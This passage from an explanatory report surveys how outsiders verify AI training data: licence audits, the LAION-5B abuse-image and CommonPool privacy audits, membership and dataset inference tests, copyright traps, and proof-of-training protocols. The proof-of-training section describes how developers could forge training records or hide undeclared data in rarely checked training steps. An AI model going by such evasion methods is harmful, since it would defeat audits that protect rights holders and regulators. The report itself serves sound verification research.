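Storing hashes is the smallest difficulty. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so the hashes for the invented corpus would take up 32 megabytes, less than many phone apps. Even a separate hash for each of Common Crawl's 250 billion pages would need only about 8 terabytes, less than a quarter of the space that the developers of the open model K2 used for its checkpoints. The raw pages take up far more space. However, someone who has only a page's hash can confirm that a copy found elsewhere matches the page, but cannot work out from the hash what the page contained.

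Keeping the raw pages may also be unlawful, because Article 4 of the EU's copyright directive limits how long copies made under it may be kept. Data protection law also limits how long a company may keep personal data, although the GDPR lets it refuse erasure where it needs the data to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. A developer could delete the pages and keep the manifest, but the manifest can be sensitive too, since a web address may contain someone's name. Hashing offers little protection for short items such as phone numbers, because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match.

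The greatest drawback is probably the litigation risk, which already discourages disclosure. An honest entry for the newspaper's pages is close to a confession, and a plaintiff can demand it in a lawsuit even if the public never sees it. A developer that never records its sources has less to hand over, and poor records can also keep owners out of a class action, as with Books3 in the Anthropic case. Destroying existing records when a lawsuit is expected leaves a developer worse off. If a US court finds that the developer meant to deprive the other side of electronic evidence, it can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to the developer.

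A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against starting the record. Voluntary formats do little to change that advice, and they will appeal most to developers whose sources are already respectable. A legal duty to make the entry when the data arrives would change the advice, because failing to make it would itself be a breach. China's standard is formally a recommendation but comes fairly close to such a duty.

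## Audits of datasets

When a developer's records are missing or doubtful, an auditor who has the dataset can recover some of the information. She can trace items to the websites they came from, compare the licence listed for a dataset with the one its creators chose, and search for illegal or personal material. In the invented corpus, for example, she could identify the shadow-library books by comparing the hashes of their original files with those of the library's files, if the developer had kept the originals.

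### Comparing licences

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was the first large audit of dataset licences and now serves mainly as a baseline. It examined 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections, which developers use for fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. For each dataset, an annotator gathered every licence mentioned on Hugging Face, on the code-sharing site GitHub and in the accompanying paper, then looked for one that the creators had given to the data and not just to its software. If there were several, the strictest counted.

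More than 70 per cent of the datasets had no specified licence on the hosting sites. After the annotators searched for the missing licences, this share fell to 30 per cent. Of the Hugging Face licences they analysed, 66 per cent were in a different category of permitted use from the creators' own licence, and the Hugging Face licence was often the more permissive of the two.

That audit accepted without checking the creators' claim that they had the right to license the data. A later paper from the same initiative, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), compared the licences of 3,916 public datasets with the terms of the websites and AI models that the data came from. The table gives shares of the content, measured in tokens for text and in hours for speech and video.

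| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's licence forbids commercial use | 21% | 26% | 33% |
| At least one source restricts commercial use | 99.8% | 78% | 99% |
| A source restricts commercial use but the dataset's licence does not | 79% | 55% | 65% |

The text figures probably overstate the problem. About half the text came from encyclopedias, mainly Wikipedia, which allows commercial reuse. Much of this text presumably counts as restricted only because it is in the same dataset as restricted material.

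The hidden terms include both acquisition rules and use rules. For text, the restriction was often a use rule from OpenAI or another developer that forbids using a model's output to build a competitor. About 70 per cent of the speech and video came from YouTube, which has an acquisition rule. Its terms forbid outsiders to crawl the site, even for videos that the uploader has released under a permissive licence. A developer who reads only the dataset's licence will see neither rule. It is unsettled whether courts would enforce them.

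Two audits from 2026 trace licences from datasets to the models trained on them and the applications that run those models. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined artifacts labelled with permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which allow almost any use if people pass on the licence text and copyright notice. It found that 96.5 per cent of the datasets lacked the licence text. Among models trained on datasets that had both the text and a notice, only about 28 per cent kept the notice.

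*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, July 2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3 per cent of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Where all three had one, permissive terms reached the application 95.1 per cent of the time, but every type of licence with stronger conditions did so less than 7 per cent of the time. For example, share-alike terms, which require people to release adaptations on the same terms, reached the application in only 739 of 15,678 chains.

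Jewitt and colleagues call this "license laundering", but a lost label is not always a breach. An application's licence normally covers only its own code, so an MIT label on a program that downloads a model does not change the model's terms. A developer whose training is fair use may not need the dataset's licence at all. The team also counted vague labels such as "other" as undeclared, so some datasets in that group may have terms. The figures are better evidence that information was lost than that the law was broken. The loss still matters because an overseer cannot enforce a research-only condition that disappeared two steps earlier.

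### Repackaging and research data

Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from the pirate library Bibliotik, circulated with a misleading label, an MIT licence that nobody had the right to grant. Companies then trained models on it and released them under their own terms, which did not mention the books. A Danish rights group forced the dataset's withdrawal in 2023.

Information about where data came from often disappears when datasets are repackaged in ordinary ways. Someone combines several datasets and uploads the result under one licence, which is the only licence the next person sees. The small language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has an Apache licence label, and Jewitt and colleagues found it in 1,656 applications. Of its 21 listed training datasets, nine have no declared licence and three have share-alike terms.

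Much of the problem comes from a few old datasets. Of the cases in which a model with a definite licence had been trained on a dataset without one, 89.5 per cent involved the most influential tenth of those datasets. For example, 1,695 applications trace back to BookCorpus, the collection of self-published books whose origins Bandy and Vincent tried to reconstruct. Correcting the records of a few such datasets would therefore help many users.

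Datasets built for research can also end up in commercial products. LAION, a non-profit, built LAION-5B for research and advised against using it in products without careful investigation. Stability AI, which had funded the dataset's development according to 404 Media, trained the commercial image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it. Midjourney and Google also trained image generators on subsets.

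The researchers who compiled CommonPool, a larger successor, likewise intended it for academic work and said they did not condone its use for deployed models. But they released it under a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use. The licence covers only their list of links and captions, not the pictures. A company could therefore comply with the licence while ignoring the research purpose, but it would still have no permission from any photographer.

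### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

Images of child sexual abuse are an unusually clear case for an auditor because possessing them is generally illegal, whatever the holder does with them. The presence of such an image in a dataset is therefore evidence of a breach.

Fortune (2023) reported that David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began checking LAION-5B in September 2023 after a tip from someone else in the field. He mainly used Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which computes fingerprints that, unlike SHA-256 hashes, can match an image to a similar one. He compared these fingerprints with those of known child sexual abuse images (Thiel, 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*). He also used classifiers and searched for pictures resembling the matches, which turned up new candidates. The researchers did not view the images, and a Canadian child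 protection organisation confirmed matches where possible.

The team examined more than 32 million of the 5.8 billion entries and validated 1,008 abuse images, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). The researchers thought this was probably "a significant undercount".

LAION withdrew the dataset at once and released a cleaned version in August 2024. LAION (2024) reported that it obtained 16.2 million hashes of suspected abuse images and links from British and Canadian organisations, and more hashes from Thiel. It compared these with hashes of its own images, so nobody had to open a link. It had computed its own hashes in 2023 to guard against tampering. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Thiel had reported.

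LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead, but the bound applies only to images already on the lists. An abuse image that no organisation had recorded would not match, and Thiel's classifiers had found some of these. As a further precaution, LAION removed millions of other entries that had suspicious captions and that its software rated as very likely unsafe.

The new version does not clean old copies. Anyone who still has an old copy can compare the two lists and delete every entry missing from the new one, but LAION can only urge people to do this. The new list is safe to publish because the removed entries include millions of harmless links, which hide the illegal ones. Stability AI said it had filtered the LAION data before training, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). An outsider would need the filtered dataset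 to check that claim.

### Personal data in CommonPool

CommonPool lists 12.8 billion captioned images, drawn from Common Crawl's archives for 2014 to 2022. For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) downloaded a random thousandth of it in April 2025. They used software to read text inside the images and flag possible names, addresses and identity numbers. The software often flagged random digits as account numbers, so the researchers checked flagged items by hand before counting them. They found images of credit cards with security codes, driving licences, passports and children's birth certificates.

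They then estimated how many CVs the whole dataset contains:

1. A keyword search found 3,770 likely CVs and cover letters, of which 3,634 would still download.
2. The team discarded illegible and obviously fake documents, leaving 805.
3. It looked for each person online and accepted a match only if at least three details agreed, such as a job title, city and graduation year. This left 168.
4. Multiplying by 1,000 gives 168,000 for the full dataset, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000.

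The true number is probably higher, since the search relied on English keywords and some real people have no public profile.

The audit also tested the face blurring that CommonPool's download program applies by default, using locations found by a face detector. The researchers ran a second detector on 100,000 images and checked the 1,445 in which only the second found a face. Of these, 854 showed real people. At that rate, the blurring misses faces in about 109 million images across the dataset. Most of the missed faces were small, but some were clear enough to recognise.

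The team had less success tracing the documents to their origin. Many of the 168 CVs came from image-hosting sites, and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had records for only 70 of their addresses. The researchers traced one document, which showed a US social security number, to a social media account in the same person's name. The dataset's copy came from a different site, so deleting the original post would not have removed it.

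An auditor may also see a different dataset from the one a developer trained on. All the image links in CommonPool worked when its curators built it in 2023, but 21.4 per cent no longer worked by April 2025. The server refused access in 19 per cent of these failures. A company that downloaded the images in 2023 may therefore hold pictures that a site has since closed off and that Hong and colleagues could not examine.

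### Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

Withdrawing a dataset stops its creator from distributing it but does not remove existing copies. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) analysed 946 papers that cited three collections of images of people, or datasets and models derived from them. Two of the collections were withdrawn in 2019: Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, with about ten million photographs, and Duke University's DukeMTMC, with surveillance video.

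MS-Celeb-1M was still available from two file-sharing and archive sites. The researchers could not find the original DukeMTMC, but they found two derived datasets that contained its images. In a sample of a fifth of the papers, they counted 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives and 73 of DukeMTMC or its derivatives in work published in 2020, which suggests several hundred uses in total that year.

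Neither withdrawal came with a clear public instruction to stop using the data. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed its dataset "because the research challenge is over". A creator of DukeMTMC apologised for breaking research ethics guidelines, but not through an official channel. Someone using a derivative dataset could easily have missed both explanations.

The licence had little effect either. MS-Celeb-1M was licensed for non-commercial research only, but just 3 of the 21 GitHub projects that offered models trained on it kept that condition. In online discussions that Peng and colleagues collected, one developer wrote that nearly everyone assumes data licences do not apply to trained models, because it would be "extremely inconvenient if they did". The evidence is anecdotal, but it fits the later audits' finding that applications rarely keep restrictive terms.

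Later evidence on the use of MS-Celeb-1M is mixed. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that people were still using it to build new datasets, including some for testing whether face recognition is fair across ethnic groups. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports that a search in December 2022 found only four projects using it. Use may have fallen, but the search relied on Google and the dataset's name, so it could have missed derivatives with other names.

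### Open datasets get the scrutiny

All of these audits started with material that developers or researchers had made public. Only 7.1 per cent of models on Hugging Face list their training datasets, so Jewitt and colleagues could trace chains only through that minority. They do not know whether the developers of those models handle licences better or worse than other developers. Such audits cannot cover the leading closed models, because their developers do not publish the data.

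The developers who disclose most therefore face the most scrutiny. LAION published its list of links and within two years had to withdraw the dataset amid worldwide publicity. A company that privately collected billions of images from the same web pages may well hold some of the same illegal ones, but Thiel could not have checked its collection. LAION argues that open datasets are safer because anyone can inspect and correct them. It has an interest in saying so, but its own case supports the argument, since an outsider found the images and others helped remove the links.

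Hong and colleagues acknowledge that audits like theirs might encourage developers to disclose even less, but note that most already disclose little. A closed developer could run the same searches privately, and the hash lists would work just as well, but outsiders would have to trust the developer's report of the results.

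## Testing a model for its training data

An outsider who cannot see a developer's data or records may still have access to the model. Training adjusts a model's weights to predict the training text better, so the model should predict a document slightly better if it was trained on it. Membership inference is a statistical test for this difference. Unlike a membership query, which the developer answers, it does not rely on the developer's honesty. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) applied the test to commercial classifiers. One of the paper's datasets held hospital discharge records, where a person's presence in the data can itself reveal something private.

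### Scores, thresholds and errors

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. To score a document x of T tokens, a tester takes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the logarithms:

s(x) = (1/T) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁ … x_{T−1})]

The tester flags the document as training data if s(x) is at or above a chosen threshold. The true positive rate is the share of training documents that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other documents that it flags. A lower threshold raises both. Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the chance that a random training document scores higher than a random document from outside the training data. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

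The plain score mostly measures how predictable a text is. A standard copyright notice scores highly on almost any model. Stronger tests therefore subtract the document's score on a reference model, a similar model trained without that document.

Suppose a publisher tests 1,000 documents, of which the developer used 100. The test has a true positive rate of 20 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. It correctly flags 20 of the used documents, misses the other 80, and wrongly flags 9 of the 900 unused ones, so about 69 per cent of its flags are right. That share can change greatly if the developer used more or fewer of the documents.

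| Documents used, out of 1,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags (average) | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 5 | 95% |
| 100 | 20 | 9 | 69% |
| 10 | 2 | 9.9 | 17% |

A flag therefore means much more when the publisher already has good reason to suspect the developer than when it is searching at random. The publisher usually does not know which row of the table applies to its case.

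### Why early tests misled

Researchers reported an AUC of around 0.8 for several early tests on language models. To measure false positives, they needed documents that were certainly not in the training data, and they often chose ones written after the developer had stopped collecting data. Such documents mention later events and discuss different topics, so a test could separate the two groups by these differences without detecting whether the model had been trained on a document.

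Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five tests on Pythia, a family of open models, using training documents and held-out documents from the same sources. The AUC stayed below 0.6 for every kind of text except computer code. One reason for the low scores is that developers train on very large corpora and usually show the model each document about once. Another is that documents outside the corpus repeat much of its text. On average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in the held-out Wikipedia articles also appeared in the training data.

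This overlap makes it unclear what "in the training data" should mean. When Duan and colleagues changed a few words in a training document, the tests confidently classified the result as absent. Rezaei and Liu (2022) found the opposite error in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*: tests often flag close neighbours of a training item as training data. They warned that a developer could use this to discredit an auditor in front of a judge. For example, if two newspapers print slightly different versions of an agency report, a flag may not show whose version the developer used.

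### Stronger tests on single documents

*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) examined how well a test could do with few limits on computing power. The researchers trained more than 4,000 reference models, some with a given document and some without it, and compared their scores with the score from the model under test. The test beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under ordinary training conditions. Repetition made detection easier, and for one small model the AUC rose from 0.57 after one pass through the data to 0.80 after ten. Of the 1,000 documents that scored highest on another model, 713 were in its training data, compared with about 500 expected from guessing.

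In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that came closer to how developers train models that people use. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into the training data. The original developer had published a model from the same stage without these documents. This model served as a nearly ideal reference.

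The researchers mainly analysed documents that were new to the model and appeared once in its training. In 85 per cent of pairs, the inserted document's score rose more than its partner's, so training leaves a trace. But the test detected only 3.8 per cent of the inserted documents at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. In the publisher's case above, that would mean about four correct flags and nine wrong ones. A refined score with a separate threshold for each source detected 31 per cent overall, but only 12.5 per cent of scientific papers. Without a reference model, no score detected more than 1.6 per cent.

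Repetition made documents easier to detect here too. The test detected 6 per cent of scientific papers that appeared once in training, 41 per cent of those that appeared four times and 79 per cent of those that appeared eight times. Later training removed much of the trace. By the end of the stage, documents from its first part kept at most 21 per cent of their peak effect. Fine-tuning removed little of what was left.

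### Testing a whole collection

Pooling many documents works much better, because they share the small gain from training while the random variation between them partly cancels out. If the average gain within a pair is d times the gain's standard deviation, a tester needs roughly (2.49/d)² pairs to detect it 80 per cent of the time with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. Banaei and colleagues measured d for three reference models.

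| Reference model | d | Matched pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same run without the inserted documents | 0.71 | 13 |
| Same data in a different order | 0.68 | 14 |
| Earlier published version of the model | 0.27 | 87 |

*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) proposes using this kind of pooling to settle disputes. A writer who suspects a developer of training on their work goes to a trusted arbiter, who gets access to the model's probabilities. The arbiter checks whether the writer's published work scores higher as a group than comparable work that the developer could not have had. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024), Puerto, Gubri and colleagues likewise found that membership tests work on language models only when the tester combines many documents.

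Commercial developers often hide the probabilities their models assign to words. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version of the test that needs only the words the model returns. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) does too, but its method can fail if the developer trained on less than half of the collection in question.

The hospital in the invented corpus is well placed to use dataset inference. It supplied 50,000 notes for research only and presumably holds similar notes from the same wards that it never released. If the supplied notes score clearly higher than the unreleased ones on the developer's commercial model, the hospital has evidence that the developer broke a use rule, even without seeing the developer's records. A novelist who suspects that one book was used has much less text to pool and no obvious comparison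 group.

Comparing a model's results on unsuitable texts can produce a false accusation. Banaei and colleagues took groups of 13 scientific papers that neither of the two models tested had trained on and compared them with posts from a question-and-answer site. The test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9 per cent of the time, because training on other papers had made all such papers easier for the models to predict. Adding more papers would not have helped, because each had the same error.

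### The missing false positive rate

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that this problem has no general solution for commercial models. To show that a score is suspicious, an accuser has to know how the same model would have scored the document if the developer had left it out of the training data. The accuser cannot build that model without the developer's data and methods, and could rarely afford to even with them. The false positive rate is therefore unknown. This matters in the United States because federal judges consider a method's known or potential error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence.

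Zhang and colleagues reject the usual sets of comparison documents, which the model is assumed not to have been trained on. Documents written after the developer's cut-off date differ from earlier ones in ways unrelated to training. Documents from just before and just after the cut-off are more alike, but the developer may have last collected data from the website a year earlier, in which case neither group is in the training data. An author could compare a published document with its unpublished drafts, but publishing the final version also changes other web pages, which the model may have been trained on.

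In one hypothetical example, J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A developer then trains a model on Wikipedia and other freely licensed pages, but not on her books. The model will still predict the text of the books better with the name "Harry Potter" than with "Leo Osborne", because so many of those pages discuss Harry Potter. Anyone who tested the model by comparing the two versions would wrongly conclude that the developer had trained it on the books.

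The argument is weaker for open models. Banaei and colleagues found that a reference model trained on the same data in a different order gave 92 per cent of the ideal reference's advantage over guessing. But anyone who has the data to train such a model can search that data for the document.

### Planting a text

Zhang and colleagues suggest creating the comparison in advance. A publisher generates N random strings, picks one at random and hides it in a web page, for instance in code that browsers do not display. It keeps the other strings secret. When the developer releases a model, the publisher uses it to score all N strings and ranks them.

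If the developer did not train on the planted string, the model cannot depend on which string the publisher drew. For any fixed model, at most k of the N strings can occupy the top k places, so the chance that the planted string is among them is at most k/N. With 1,000 strings, the planted string would rank first by luck once in 1,000 tries. The publisher can calculate this without a reference model or any knowledge of how the developer trained its model.

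The publisher has to draw the planted string at random from its list, and the string must be so meaningless that nobody quotes it elsewhere. The publisher should deposit the full list with someone else beforehand. Otherwise it could later invent 999 alternatives that the model scores badly. It also has to report every attempt, because if it plants 1,000 strings, each with its own list of 1,000, about one will rank first by chance.

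A test with a low false positive rate can still fail to detect training data. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, inserted invented sequences into books, as map-makers add fictitious streets to catch copyists, and trained a model of 1.3 billion weights from scratch. Long sequences repeated many times gave an AUC of 0.75, meaning that a trap would outscore a comparison sequence three times out of four. This is well above chance, but any single trap provides only weak evidence.

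Repeating a trap also makes it more likely to be removed, because developers remove duplicates. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests varying each copy slightly, but acknowledges that a developer who looks for traps may be able to remove them. Publishers also cannot plant traps in copies that a developer already holds, so authors whose books are in old shadow libraries have to rely on other evidence.

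### Text that a model reproduces

A model sometimes reproduces long passages of a particular work. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) defines a text as memorised if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. A long, distinctive match is better evidence of training than a score, because chance does not plausibly explain it. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the usual minimum length as 50 tokens, or about 37 words, and says researchers should also test text that the model cannot have trained on. A plot summary is much weaker evidence, because a model could produce one from a book's Wikipedia page. Some authors cited such summaries from ChatGPT when they sued OpenAI.

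*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 200 books on 14 models. Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of the first Harry Potter book and *1984*. The table shows how much of two books lies in passages that a model would reproduce at least once in 100 attempts. One of them is *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta. Both books are in Books3, a collection that the developers used to train all three models in the table.

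| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Meta trained on Kadrey's novel, but testing its models for memorised text would hardly have shown it. Pythia's result for *Harry Potter* is just as uninformative. The membership test of Hayes and colleagues can identify training documents that a memorisation test would miss. It correctly identified 713, none of which could realistically have been recovered from the model, since even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

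Cooper and colleagues also checked for false matches, which many earlier studies had not done. For a novel published after Llama's training, the only match was the copyright notice. Phi 4 was not trained on whole copyrighted books, but it reproduced a few passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were famous quotations, including one from a speech by Barack Obama, and the model had probably learned them from other sources. A match on a well-known passage therefore does not show that the developer had the book.

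### Use in court

*Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports that more than a hundred copyright suits over generative AI were pending in August 2026. Plaintiffs who try to prove from a model's behaviour that it was trained on their work have typically relied on text it reproduces, not on membership scores. In November 2025, a Munich court found that ChatGPT's model contained copies of song lyrics that appeared in its answers. The High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion that month.

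US courts have not yet decided whether a model can itself be a copy of a work it has memorised. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to treat it as one only where the work is easy to extract. Lemley has represented defendants in several of these cases, including Meta and Anthropic, but the prediction is not wholly favourable to them, since a model that readily reproduces a whole novel would count as a copy of it.

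Cooper and colleagues argue that memorisation is a poor basis for a class action because it varies so much from book to book. The authors who sued Anthropic over its pirated library could rely on download records and catalogues that covered hundreds of thousands of works. Copyright owners who relied on memorisation would have to test each model for each book.

### Which copy the developer used

A membership test or a memorised passage gives evidence that a model was trained on a work, but little evidence of how the developer acquired it. A perfect test would flag all 350,000 books in the hypothetical corpus, whether the developer bought or pirated them.

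*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) tries to infer the source anyway, from the fact that 80 of its 81 test books appear in Books3 or LibGen. This evidence is circumstantial, because large shadow libraries hold most well-known books and a purchased copy has the same text. Cooper also disputes the paper's main measurements of memorisation, which count matches as short as five words, and decided to publish the criticism after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about citing the paper.

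A tester with enough documents may sometimes be able to tell from differences between copies which version a developer used. When Banaei and colleagues trained on the source files of scientific papers, the trace was only about a third as strong in text taken from PDFs of the same papers. A publisher could also plant a different random string in each customer's copy. If one customer's string ranked first, the publisher would know whose copy had reached the developer, but not whether the customer had sold it or a pirate site had taken it.

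A negative result is even less informative to an overseer. At the detection rate Banaei and colleagues found, a test misses 96 of every 100 documents that the developer trained on once, so low scores cannot show that the developer left the hospital's notes out. To show that, the developer would need evidence made during training.

Testing a model also cannot reveal when its developer bought the training data. For example, no test of Claude could show that Anthropic pirated some books before it bought them.

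## Cryptographic and hardware proof of training

The developer of the invented corpus could try to show that it left out the hospital's notes by publishing everything it trained on, but much of that may be confidential or a trade secret. Researchers are therefore looking for ways to prove three separate claims without publishing the data:

- the developer used this data
- it used no other data
- it obtained the data lawfully

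### Committing to a dataset

A developer usually makes a commitment, or fingerprint of a dataset, with a Merkle tree, which combines file hashes in pairs. For a dataset of four documents, A to D, it works like this:

1. The developer hashes each document.
2. It joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the result, then does the same for C and D.
3. It joins those two results and hashes them again. This last hash is the root, which the developer publishes or deposits with a regulator.

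To prove later that C is in the dataset, the developer shows C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. Anyone can recompute the root from these without seeing the other documents. A tree for a million documents has 20 levels, so such a proof needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. If the developer sorts the hashes first, it can also prove that the dataset contains no exact copy of a document by showing two neighbouring entries between which its hash would fall, but this doesn't rule out altered copies.

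The root does not show what the developer did with the dataset. It could commit to one collection and train on another.

### Replaying part of a training run

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a record that ties a model to its training. The developer saves the weights at intervals, along with a list of the data that produced each change, hashes of that data, and settings such as the size of each adjustment. A verifier loads one set of saved weights, trains on the listed data and compares the result with the next set. Different chips round differently, so the verifier accepts a small discrepancy. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) suggested that a public data trust could use this method to catch a developer that first trained on privately scraped data and then on the trust's.

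The developer writes the record and could therefore falsify it. A crude forgery would present the finished weights as the random starting point. Researchers have since found subtler methods, which involve choosing convenient starting weights, constructing data that steers training towards a known result, or joining the records of two runs. Proof of learning also protects only against cheats who use less computation than honest training would take, and a company hiding its use of a pirated library might be willing to use more.

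Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, designed a stricter protocol:

1. The developer hashes every document and combines the hashes with a number of its choice to produce a random seed.
2. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document gives a completely different order, so the developer cannot easily tailor the data to a result.
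3. The developer trains and saves checkpoints at regular intervals.
4. It gives the verifier the data, code and checkpoints, and the verifier recomputes the seed.
5. The verifier tests a sample of documents from each segment, the stretch between two checkpoints. A model briefly predicts text it has just trained on unusually well, so the gain should peak at the next checkpoint.
6. The verifier retrains suspicious segments and some random ones.

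If a segment starts at weights W₀, the developer reports W at the end and the verifier obtains V, the verifier calculates:

error = ‖V − W‖ / [(‖V − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖) / 2]

The error is the distance between the two results, divided by how far the weights moved. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below an agreed tolerance.

The main experiments used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, and about 8.8 billion tokens. Testing 1 per cent of the documents would take about 1.3 per cent of the original training computation, not counting any retraining. The tests were good at exposing a developer that claimed to have used data it had skipped. Undeclared data was harder to find, because a verifier cannot test documents it does not know about. Retraining did reveal an extra 5 per cent of GitHub text in a segment, but the verifier has to choose the right segment.

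Suppose the developer of the invented corpus divides its training run into 1,000 segments and hides the clinical notes in 20 of them. A verifier that retrains 50 segments at random has about a 65 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 20. If all the notes are in one segment, the chance is 5 per cent. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect copyright violations, because these may involve only small additions to the data.

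The verifier also sees everything the developer wanted to keep private. To avoid this, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) suggests running the checks on a sealed computer cluster that both sides trust, so the verifier holds only hashes.

### Recording every step

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes what is now the best demonstrated method of showing that a developer used no undeclared data. Its software records every update to the weights, along with fingerprints of the weights before and after the update, of the training program's other working values, and of the data. The fingerprint after one step has to match the fingerprint before the next, which makes it hard to add extra training between steps. A developer who wanted to cheat would have to hide the extra training inside a recorded step, and the software replays a random 1 per cent of those steps.

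Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest model, it added at most 19 per cent to training time and 11 per cent to memory use. It almost always detected hidden data when there was enough of it to tamper with the model's behaviour.

Smaller amounts of undeclared data are easier to hide. If the software replays each step with a probability of 1 per cent, and a replay always exposes undeclared data, the chance of catching a developer who uses such data in k steps is 1 − 0.99ᵏ. A novel of 100,000 tokens fills 49 windows of 2,048 tokens. If these fall in 49 different steps, the chance of catching the developer is about 39 per cent. With 500 such steps, it is over 99 per cent. The method would therefore almost certainly expose a hidden shadow library, but reliably detecting a single novel would require replaying far more steps.

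The tested version also depends on a scrambled program that runs on the developer's own machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge, copy or alter it. That may be reasonable for academics entering a public leaderboard, the system's first intended use, but it is a strong assumption for a large company facing billions of dollars in damages. A version that relied on cryptographic proof would not need this assumption but would be slower.

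### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that someone carried out a computation correctly without revealing the private inputs. To prove how a model was trained, the developer commits to the dataset and the finished weights, then proves that a stated procedure produced the weights from the dataset. The developer writes the training program as a very large set of equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. The verifier's random challenges would almost certainly expose a false claim.

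Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less, but generating one takes a lot of computation because the proof has to account for every intermediate value. A training run produces far more of these values than a finished model does in giving a single answer.

*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) defined the idea formally and tested it on logistic regression, a simple statistical model. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) extended it to a neural network. The paper's system, Kaizen, combines the proofs for successive training steps into one proof that takes about a tenth of a second to check, however long the training was.

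*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, in which the developer first proves which committed data produced the model. An outsider can then choose a question about that data, and the developer proves its answer. One test audit, which cost $108, checked whether any of 1,020 flower photographs resembled a copyright holder's picture. It compared visual features, so it could find altered copies that a hash would miss.

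Proof-of-training work on language models has mostly covered fine-tuning. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews VeriLoRA, a system for proving a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the main weights fixed.

| Source | What the proof covers | Time to make it |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression on 262,144 records | About an hour, plus up to 10 minutes |
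| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | One step for an image classifier with 10 million weights | 22 minutes |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | One step on one image for a small classifier | 48 seconds to 5.5 minutes, depending on precision |
| VeriLoRA, in Xia and colleagues | One light fine-tuning step for a model with 3 to 13 billion weights | 2 to 4 minutes |

Proving a training step with VeriLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long as performing it. At the top of its range, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 29 days on one processor. The proof would also not cover the data used to train the original model, which is the subject of most of the copyright disputes.

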